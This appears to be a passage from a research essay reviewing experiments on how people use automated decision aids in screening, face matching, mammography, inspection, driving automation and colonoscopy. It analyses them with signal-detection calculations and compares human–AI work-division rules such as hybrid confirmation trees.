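In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) replaced the dots with X-ray images of bags and asked people to look for a knife. The aid was again right 93% of the time and gave a yes-or-no answer in words. In three experiments, they varied when the answer appeared, how certain the target was and how often a bag held a knife. Performance was similar throughout and came closest to the coin flip, so people were even further from the ideal than in the dot task.

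Bartlett and McCarley suggested that designers could use probability matching to predict roughly how well a person and an aid will do together. Given the results of the baggage experiments, designers of search tasks should also calculate the coin-flip result. For a person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2, probability matching gives 183 misses per 1,000 signals and the coin flip gives 234, compared with 159 for the aid alone.

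Matching faces is closer to a real job, since border officers have to decide whether a traveller is the person in the passport photograph. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people compared two faces with help from a simulated recognition system. The researchers modelled the system on a real algorithm but added errors to see whether people would catch them. People did better with its help, but never as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and let some of its errors through.

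*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that 101 of these participants judged 75.8% of the pairs correctly alone and 85.0% with the system. The system itself judged 97.6% correctly, making 2 errors in 84 pairs. The aided participants made between 12 and 13 errors on average, so even if they had repeated both of the system's errors, they must have overruled it about ten times when it was right.

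*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared the data from all five experiments with the models above, and the results were again closest to the predictions of the least efficient models.

The same thing happened in lie detection. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 online participants short written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines. Some of the accounts contained lies. Participants saw a fictitious AI model's rating of each account, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers scored both sets of ratings by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random lie gets a more suspicious rating than a random true account.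 Guessing scores 0.5. The more accurate model scored 0.90, and people who saw its ratings scored 0.76. If the ratings follow normal distributions, these scores correspond to d′ values of about 1.8 for the model and 1.0 for the people.

The participants moved furthest from the model's rating when the model was most confident, especially when it rated someone as lying. The scale partly explains this, because an extreme rating leaves more room to move away from it. But it doesn't explain why they moved further from ratings of lying than from ratings of honesty. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that others are telling the truth and fear the social consequences of calling someone a liar. If so, the participants may have applied a stricter cutoff for judging someone a liar than the researchers intended. That would not by itself lower the area under the curve, since the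 measure covers every possible cutoff.

### Better aids, bigger losses

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020), participants worked with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved their discrimination, but participants came close to the best possible result with the 60% aid and fell far short with the better ones. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, points out that the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to nearly ignore it. People who ignore all aids will therefore look efficient with a bad one, so the result doesn't mean that participants were more skilled at using the 60% aid.

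A person with a d′ of 2 who works alone misses 159 of 1,000 signals. Ideal use of an aid that is correct 60% of the time would reduce this to 154, so someone who ignores the aid misses 5 more signals than necessary. With an aid that is correct 96% of the time, ideal use would reduce the misses to 34, and someone who ignores it misses 125 more. An organisation that buys a better aid therefore loses more of the possible benefit unless people also change how they use it.

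Hard tasks have a similar effect, as Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found with 127 people. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked students in Taiwan to sort shapes into circles and ellipses with an aid that was right 82% of the time. The aid improved accuracy only on the hard shapes, and the gain was about one percentage point in the first of two experiments, each with 36 students. The two findings can both be true because a hard task leaves more room for the aid to help, so people may gain more from it while still wasting more of what it offers.

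The students in Taiwan did pay attention to the aid. In the first experiment, they were about 8 points less accurate on hard shapes when it was wrong than when it was right. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who got fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the good aid misled them, reasoning that they weren't engaged. These students may instead have relied on the aid most. If so, the first experiment underestimates how much people follow an aid.

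### Evidence from many kinds of task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments by human reviewers. It pools more than 300 results from over 100 recent experiments and, like the laboratory studies, compares the combination of person and AI against the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

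Combining people with AI led to losses where the AI was better than the person and gains where the person was better, a difference that the average does not show. The two-cutoff calculation gives the same pattern for people who make only part of the ideal shift. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites the finding that combinations also lost performance in tasks where people made decisions and gained in tasks where they created something. Detection is a decision task, so the gains in creative work are no reason to expect a gain at a checkpoint.

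A later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a larger loss. AI agents searched for studies, extracted the results and combined them according to a protocol that researchers had registered in advance. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown. With so little human involvement, errors in reading the studies might also go unnoticed.

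The benchmark may also exaggerate the loss slightly. When a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in a given experiment has probably been a little lucky, so the combination is compared with a score that is slightly too high. This isn't a problem in most of the laboratory studies, where the researchers set the aid's accuracy themselves.

### How far the results apply at work

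Many of the participants were students who had used the aid for less than an hour. A screener or radiologist works with the same aid for months or years and may learn how it tends to behave. But the participants in the dot task were told after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work, and they still didn't learn to use the aid well. Professional screeners also used their aid poorly when they cleared so many red frames around real bombs.

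Signals are also far more common in the laboratory. In most of these experiments, about half of the cases contained a signal, so an alarm from a good aid was nearly always right. At a real checkpoint nearly every alarm is false, so a screener may be right to overrule most of them. The baggage experiments are somewhat reassuring because efficiency was similar when knives were more common and when they were less common. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, likewise found that an aid helped people notice mismatched faces when these were rare, though it could also bias them. But laboratory sessions are too short to test people on signals as rare as bombs.

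Experiments with simulated aids may also overestimate the best performance a person and an aid could achieve together. In the dot task, the aid's errors were unrelated to how hard an image was for a person, whereas real aids and people tend to fail on the same cases. This overlap lowers the best possible joint performance but not the aid's performance alone, so the finding that people using the aid do worse than the aid alone is more reliable than any estimate of how far they fall short of the best possible joint performance.

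### Why people overrule a better detector

People may simply be cautious about moving their cutoffs. Without any aid, they also adjust too little when signals become rarer or errors become more serious. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Tikhomirov and colleagues use the same word for people's small shifts in response to an aid. If this caution is the whole explanation, the problem has little to do with machines, and persuading people to trust the aid would not solve it.

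In a 2020 conference talk, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley reported that people working with an aid that had a d′ of 3 were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. This is some evidence that people discount advice because it comes from a machine, but it isn't proof. Two people can discuss a case, and they are often about equally good at the task, which makes them less likely to lose accuracy by combining their judgements badly.

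Overconfidence is another possible explanation. In the face-matching experiments, 29 of the 101 participants thought they were better than the computer. They gained 6.6 percentage points from its help, while the others gained 10.2. In the lie-detection experiment, people who thought they had outperformed the model also moved further from its ratings. However, both groups of researchers asked these questions after the task, so how well people used the aid may have shaped their answers. In a follow-up with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, Carragher and colleagues asked both before and after the task. Those who trusted the system more relative to themselves gained more, but even people who trusted it did worse on average than the system alone. A few participants reached 100% with its help.

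People may also underestimate the aid. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time, but different groups were told that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Only the group told 90% estimated its reliability accurately, and even the group told the true figure underestimated it. Telling people how accurate an aid is is therefore not enough to make them believe it, perhaps because seeing one error affects their estimate more than reading a percentage in the instructions.

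In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tried to separate some of these causes. They asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors and sort out faulty products by the length of bars on a screen. Half of the products were faulty. Working alone, the students had a d′ of 1.8. Half of the students then worked with a good aid (d′ = 2.6) and half with a weak one (d′ = 1.05). In each group, half learned after every decision whether they had been right.

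With the good aid and no feedback, the students reached a d′ of only 2.0, not significantly better than without the aid. With feedback they reached 2.5, just under the aid alone. Feedback made a large difference, so its absence at work is probably one reason people make poor use of good aids. It can't be the only reason, since the participants in the dot task used their aid poorly even with feedback. Feedback also has to continue after practice, because all the students had received it during 80 practice trials with the aid.

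Before the main trials, the students rated their trust in the good aid about as highly as their confidence in themselves, although it detected much better than they did. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more when it raised no alarm, and their joint d′ was higher. If overconfidence were the main cause of underuse, students with more confidence in themselves should have used the aid less, but they didn't.

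Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people want to contribute, and that letting the aid do everything feels like not doing the job when the task is theirs and the aid is there to help. They point to a study of advice between people in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices took no more than 40% of the advice available to them. People seem to try to give everyone on a team some say. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also puts this motive first and adds that the person answerable for a decision may feel uneasy about merely approving the machine's answer. The explanation is plausible, but Wiczorek and Meyer arrived at it because their other explanations had failed. They didn't measure the wish to contribute or give some students a role without it.

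### When the aid is worse than the person

The best evidence for their explanation comes from the students with the weak aid. They trusted it less than themselves, so they should have relied on their own judgment. They still followed the aid to some extent, and their d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.6, with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people give too little weight to good aids and too much to poor ones.

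Other experiments with poor aids found less harm. The 60% aid in Bartlett and McCarley's 2020 study didn't help, but the researchers reported no loss. People who saw the ratings of the weak lie-detection model scored 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the aids in the Taiwanese experiments was right only half the time, which made it worthless. Reading it slowed students down without changing their accuracy much.

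The students in Tel Aviv did worse than this, but the size of their cutoff shifts doesn't explain why. For a person with a d′ of 1.8, the ideal shift in response to the weak aid is 0.47. The students shifted by about 0.55 with feedback and 0.35 without it. These shifts are close to ideal and should have raised their d′ to about 2.0. The next table compares each group's performance to two predictions. The first assumes that everyone shifted the cutoff by the group's average amount in every case. The second assumes that they copied the aid just often enough to produce the same average shift and ignored it in the other cases.

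| Aid | Feedback | Average shift (ideal) | d′ with steady cutoffs | d′ with occasional copying | d′ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 1.15 (1.22) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Good | No | 0.70 (1.22) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.55 (0.47) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Weak | No | 0.35 (0.47) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Occasional copying comes closer in all four groups. By this calculation, the students would have copied the good aid in about 70% of cases with feedback and 45% without it, and the weak aid in about 35% with feedback and 20% without it. Copying at random always produces a result between the person's and the aid's, so this habit could explain both why people do worse than a good aid and why they do worse with a poor aid than they would alone. It would also fit the idea that people share decisions with an aid as they would with a colleague.

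The calculation relies on averages for groups of 20, so it is only suggestive. Random copying could also never produce the gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found where the person was better than the AI.

The students may also have become worse at judging the bars themselves. To explain the results without feedback, their own d′ would have had to fall from 1.8 to about 1.4 with the weak aid and to about 1.0 with the good one. They may have grown tired, since the aided trials came last, or looked less carefully because the aid had already given them an answer.

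## How an aid changes the person's own looking

The two-cutoff calculation assumes that a person's d′ with the aid is the same as in a test without it. But an aid can also change how well people look for targets. They may search less carefully where the aid has marked nothing, lose concentration when they only have to stand by, or lose skill after months of relying on the aid. The evidence for these effects varies a lot in quality, and some of the apparent decline only reflects people using a stricter cutoff.

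### Cancers without a mark

In a British trial, 50 readers of breast X-rays judged 180 cases with and without an aid that marked suspicious spots on a printed copy. The marks did not significantly change their hit or false-alarm rates. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what happened when the aid missed a cancer. The trial contained only about 16 such cases, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The aid had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and left 9 unmarked.

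Twenty readers judged the new set with the aid's marks. They found so few cancers that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers, without marks, to check whether the cases were simply hard.

| Share of cases that readers recalled for more tests | With the aid's marks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the aid marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
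| Cancers that it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Harmless cases | 10% | 14% |

The difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the difference between the groups. When the researchers left out six cancers that were probably undetectable on an X-ray, readers with the aid still found only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. However, 12 of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so the aided group was not obviously less qualified.

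Part of the loss came from a stricter cutoff. Readers with the aid recalled 6% of the harmless unmarked cases, while readers without it recalled 12%. These averages give a d′ on unmarked cases of about 0.75 with the aid and 1.07 without it. A reader with a d′ of 1.07 who recalled only 6% of the harmless cases would have found about 32% of the unmarked cancers. By this rough calculation, the stricter cutoff explains 14 of the 25 percentage points lost on unmarked cancers, and poorer discrimination explains the other 11. Without the six doubtful cancers, the cutoff explains about 15 of 21 points.

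Readers had good reason to be stricter when the aid marked nothing. In the original trial, it had left roughly 5 to 10% of the cancers and 15 to 28% of the harmless cases unmarked, so the odds of cancer after a blank printout were about a third of what they were before it. Nobody told the readers that the aid had missed far more cancers in the new set. Four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the usual proportion. The same could happen in a hospital if new X-ray equipment made an aid less accurate and nobody noticed.

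Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a blank printout could have misled readers. Readers may have stopped searching too soon, which would lower their d′. Or they may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the aid hadn't marked it, which would change their cutoff. The original trial offers some support for the second explanation, because readers who were unsure about a harmless case on their own tended to move towards clearing it when they had the aid. Telling people to search thoroughly would help with the first problem but not the second.

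### Looking without noticing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tried to measure directly how people search. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

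Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed an industrial robot had already inspected the boards they were checking and put red marks on the defects it found. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks. They marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task and left five unmarked in the last quarter.

Participants who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. Yet over the first three quarters, the groups had uncovered similar areas and spent similar amounts of time. Both uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to 11. Both also said afterwards that they had worked hard, done a good job and felt responsible for the task.

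Cymek and colleagues conclude that people working after the robot probably kept up the physical search but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this to airline pilots who look at the autopilot's mode display but don't notice that the mode is wrong. If this conclusion is right, measuring inspectors' speed or recording where they look would not reveal the problem.

The evidence is not strong, though. The statistical comparison of areas and times left out the last quarter, the only part in which the robot missed anything. The participants had also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. The reported p-value for the difference in detection, 0.029, appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value between 0.06 and 0.07. Cymek and colleagues also gave no false-alarm rates. Participants may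 have noticed a faint scratch and let it pass because the robot had not marked it, just as some mammogram readers may have.

The experiment was about social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what and when their partner performs well. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier work in which people did not loaf with a moderately reliable partner and could work harder with a poor one. If the same is true of machines, the best aids would reduce people's effort most. But in an earlier experiment with robots, people who filled gift bags with cotton balls showed no drop in output.

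Complacency is a related explanation that doesn't depend on feeling part of a team. People who have seen an aid work well for a long time may check it less. Some reduction is sensible, because checking cases that are almost certainly harmless takes time from others. It becomes complacency when people check less than the aid's error rate and the harm from a miss justify. The circuit-board experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the people who worked alone saw neither a partner nor any marks.

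### Who watches the road

A driver has to watch the road continuously rather than judge separate cases, and a pedestrian may appear after hours in which nothing happened. People are bad at this kind of task. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

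SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Its standard treats detection as a separate task, called object and event detection and response, which covers watching the surroundings, recognizing anything that matters and responding to it. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver is responsible for detection the whole time. The car may well detect a pedestrian and brake, but the driver has to keep watching in case it doesn't. At level 3, the system is responsible for detection while it is switched on. The driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system signals.

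Level 2 automation takes over the physical work that keeps a driver busy, but the driver must still watch the road. The car is like an advisory aid that gives hardly any advice, since it usually looks and feels the same whether it has failed to detect a pedestrian or the road is empty. At level 3, the driver only has to notice a request to take over, which is easier than watching, but then needs time to understand the traffic. Under a United Nations regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems, drivers normally have at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

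### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. Although the system was meant to drive by itself, the operator's detection task was like that of a level 2 driver, because Uber relied on her to watch the road and intervene without being asked. She also had to check diagnostic messages on a screen and tag events for later review, which meant looking away from the road.

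The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But it repeatedly reclassified her as a different kind of object, discarding the record of her earlier movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. At 1.2 seconds, while travelling at about 40 miles per hour, it determined that a collision was imminent.

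The system did not brake hard even then. Uber had disabled its emergency manoeuvres because they were erratic, and the Volvo's factory emergency braking was also off whenever the computer was driving. In effect, Uber had given the system a very strict cutoff for emergency braking and left the operator to catch the resulting misses. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

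No driver could have reacted to that alert in time. At 40 miles per hour, someone who takes a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in 2.3 seconds at its original speed. The operator could have stopped only if she had herself noticed Herzberg at least 2.3 seconds before the collision. The car had detected something 3.3 seconds before that point but did not alert her then.

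The operator was not watching the road. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that less than five months before the crash Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, while Cruise, a competitor, still used two.

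According to the NTSB, the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, so the crash is not a clear example of attention fading over a long watch. Phones also distract people in ordinary cars, but a driver who looks away from the road there soon drifts out of the lane, while this operator's car carried on as normal.

### Slow responses at the wheel

Tests on real roads suggest that partial automation affects attention even when drivers aren't using a phone. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (Biondi, 2024) describes a study in which Biondi and his colleagues asked drivers to press a small switch whenever they felt a vibration, which came every three to five seconds. Drivers responded more slowly when the car controlled its own steering and speed. The researchers concluded that the drivers had too little to do and were becoming less alert.

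Biondi now warns that drivers may instead respond slowly because supervising both the car and the road is harder than driving. Other researchers found similar delays and interpreted them this way. One group also recorded brain activity and found signs of relaxation, which fits the original explanation better. The cause matters to designers because giving drivers more to do might help if they are bored but make things worse if they are overloaded. Responding to a vibration is also much easier than noticing a pedestrian on a dark road, so the delays don't show how many hazards drivers would miss.

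### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A person who often works with an aid may also detect less well without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI aids draw a box on the screen around suspected growths. Clinics judge doctors by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

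Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors found adenomas at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an aid. After its introduction, the aid was on some days and off others, and the main comparison covers only examinations without it. In those examinations, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

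The researchers think doctors who got used to the aid became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an aid was on, and another in which mammogram readers were worse at detection when they expected computer support. If that explanation is right, the doctors may have kept their skill but tried less hard. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to find adenomas.

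The centres didn't randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the aid was introduced, so something other than the aid may have changed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the aid. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the increase came mainly from the suspension of Poland's bowel screening programme in January 2022, which left more room for patients with other reasons for a colonoscopy. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. But the suspension also changed which patients they saw, and the records lacked a reason for the examination in over a third of cases.

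The results on days with the aid make a change in patients more plausible. An analysis of 20 randomized trials had found that such aids raise the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with the aid should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the aid could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The adenoma detection rate doesn't show which happened because, unlike a hit rate, it depends on how many patients have adenomas.

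The harm to patients is also uncertain. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods. They found six cancers before and eight afterwards, too few to compare.

### What happened after the aid was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested for a longer-lasting loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an aid, then with one, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) that looked 5 millimetres or larger.

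| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the aid was removed. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it. Their detection rate was also higher after they lost the aid than before they got it, mainly because the doctors who found the most polyps were doing a larger share of the examinations by then. After adjustment for differences between doctors, almost none of that increase remained. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, where any loss might be greatest.

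The Polish and Norwegian results don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that working with an aid may have a temporary effect that disappears once the aid is gone. Such an effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and called that evidence an early signal.

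Doctors who learn with an aid from the beginning may never acquire the skill that others could lose. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees taught with an aid had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But they compared only six doctors, and used existing records rather than assigning trainees to an aid at random.

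### What a lower d′ does to the pair

In the running example, the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of 2. Suppose working with the aid lowers the person's d′ to 0.75 or to 0.5. The drop to 0.75 is about the same proportion that mammogram readers lost on unmarked cases. The table shows how many of 1,000 signals go undetected. The aid alone misses 159.

| Person's d′ | Person alone | Ideal shift, adjusted to the lower d′ | Ideal shift for a d′ of 1 | Half the ideal shift for a d′ of 1 |
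|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 309 | 152 | 152 | 177 |
| 0.75 | 354 | 157 | 160 | 203 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 159 | 169 | 231 |

People who knew that their own detection had worsened could limit the loss by overruling the aid less often. The pair would then lose only the 7 detections the person had been adding. But people may not notice that they have become worse. The participants who followed the robot missed more defects than those who worked alone but rated their own performance about as highly. If people keep their old cutoffs, even someone who had used the aid perfectly makes the result worse than the aid alone. The loss is much larger for people who already gave the aid too little weight. For someone who shifts their cutoffs by half the ideal amount, a fall in d′ from 1 to 0.75 adds 26 misses.

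If the aid fails or is switched off, the person alone misses 354 or 401 signals instead of 309. A backup plan based on the person's original test result will therefore underestimate the misses.

A weak aid can do more harm in this way than a strong one, because the pair depends more on the person. A person with a d′ of 2 misses 159 signals alone and 140 with ideal use of an aid whose d′ is 1. If having the aid lowers the person's own d′ to 1.83, the benefit disappears. At 1.5, the pair misses 197 signals even with ideal use of the aid. A weak aid therefore helps a person who already detects signals well only if it takes little of their attention.

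### Keeping people attentive

Planted test targets can reveal whether people are still looking. Airports, for example, insert images of threats into X-rays of real bags, but testers can use these to detect reduced search only if the aid leaves some of them unmarked. Otherwise, a screener who checks only the aid's red frames could get a perfect score. Testers also need to count false alarms, because a higher hit rate may only mean that the extra targets have made screeners more willing to report a threat.

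The evidence that planted targets improve people's looking, rather than just measure it, is mostly indirect. Planted targets give people something to find and allow immediate feedback. In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, feedback greatly improved the results of students with the good aid, but it may have changed how much weight they gave the aid rather than how carefully they looked. Planting targets is also much harder on a road than in an X-ray image.

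Driver monitoring deals more directly with people who look away. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can sound a warning after a long glance at a phone. The interior camera in the Tempe test car only recorded the operator. The UN regulation for level 3 systems requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. But a camera can't detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it. It would probably have rated the people in the circuit-board experiment as attentive, since they uncovered nearly the whole board. Asking drivers to respond to a signal tests more than their gaze, but Biondi's warning still applies, because a slow response doesn't show whether the driver is bored or overloaded.

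Two operators can rely on each other, although the second might also notice when the first looks away. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

The colonoscopy studies offer little support for the idea that regular practice without the aid protects people from losing skill. After the Polish centres introduced the aid, doctors still did almost half of the examinations in the study without it, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If the aid caused that fall, frequent practice did not prevent it, but the fall may have had another cause, in which case the doctors may not have lost any skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific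 American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Sessions without the aid still let an organisation remeasure people's unaided d′ and recalculate what the person and the aid can achieve together.

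## Choosing how to divide the work

When an aid advises a person, the result depends on how well the person weighs the aid's answer and how carefully they still look for themselves. A designer can avoid relying on the person's weighing by using a fixed rule to combine the two answers, or by dividing the cases between the person and the aid so that there are no answers to combine.

Amin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to consider using the aid alone. In their model, an aid always does better with an ideal person than alone. But if people overlook how much their evidence overlaps with the aid's, a good enough aid will always do better alone. When the overlap is moderate, the aid has to be clearly better than the person for this to happen, but when it is severe, any advantage is enough.

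The comparisons below use the running example, in which the person has a d′ of 1, the aid has a d′ of 2, and their errors are independent. The aid alone misses 159 of 1,000 signals and raises 159 false alarms per 1,000 harmless cases. If the person made ideal use of the aid's yes-or-no advice, both figures would fall to 152.

### One alarm or two

If the organisation acts on every alarm from the aid and has a person check the cases the aid cleared, either of them can report a signal. If the person keeps their usual cutoff, only 49 signals in 1,000 escape both. But both must clear a harmless case to avoid a false alarm, so false alarms rise from 159 to 418.

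Even when misses are very harmful, lowering the aid's cutoff works better than adding the person under this rule. If the cutoff were low enough for the aid alone to raise 418 false alarms, it would miss only 36 signals. The person catches 110 of the aid's misses but adds 260 false alarms, while lowering the aid's cutoff to catch another 110 signals would add about 206. The joint d′ is 1.86, which is worse than the aid's 2, because the rule gives a weak detector's alarm the same weight as a strong detector's.

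Under the opposite rule, the person reviews only the aid's alarms and can cancel them, so the aid and the person must both report a signal before anyone acts. The error counts then swap, to 418 misses and 49 false alarms. A stricter aid working alone would miss 365 signals, with the same 49 false alarms.

These rules work better when the detectors have similar sensitivity. Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 reach a combined d′ of 1.25 under either rule, close to the 1.3 that ideal use of advice would give. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and both cutoffs are midway between the distributions, the person needs a d′ of about 1.2 for the pair to beat the aid. This is why the "either one is enough" rule would have beaten the aid in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task, where people had a d′ of about 2.2 and the aid had a d′ of 3.

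Better cutoffs also help. The person checking cleared cases should report a signal only on very strong evidence. If their cutoff is so strict that they would find just 14% of signals working alone, and the aid becomes very slightly stricter, the pair misses 151 signals and still raises 159 false alarms, which is slightly better than the aid alone. Someone who reviews alarms should likewise cancel one only when nearly certain that the case is harmless. With the ideal cutoff, that pair misses 171 signals and raises 139 false alarms, a d′ of 2.03. A manager who tells the second checker to stop anything that looks at all suspicious loses this gain.

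Both rules work less well when the two detectors make the same errors. If their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, the "either" rule misses 97 signals instead of 49 and still raises 370 false alarms, so the joint d′ falls to 1.63.

Reviewing cleared cases also takes much more work than reviewing alarms. When signals are rare, the aid raises an alarm in about 16% of cases and clears the other 84%. If one case in 1,000 holds a signal, only about one cleared case in 5,300 does, so a person reviewing cleared cases will spend nearly all their time on cases without a signal. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's d′ does not fall under these conditions, which is doubtful.

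### A second person to break ties

A rule can also bring in a second person when the first disagrees with the aid. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person judges the case independently and decides it. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and a machine, but the second person only has to judge cases where their vote could change the outcome.

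Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the advice arrangement using 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tree by taking the answers that people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of people for each case, and calculating what the tree would have decided.

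The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Pooled across the datasets, the gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The pooled figure depends heavily on the rearrest data, which contain more than half of the cases and showed a gain of 5.8 points. When each dataset is weighted equally, the average gain is 3.4 points. In four of the datasets, the interval for the gain includes zero.

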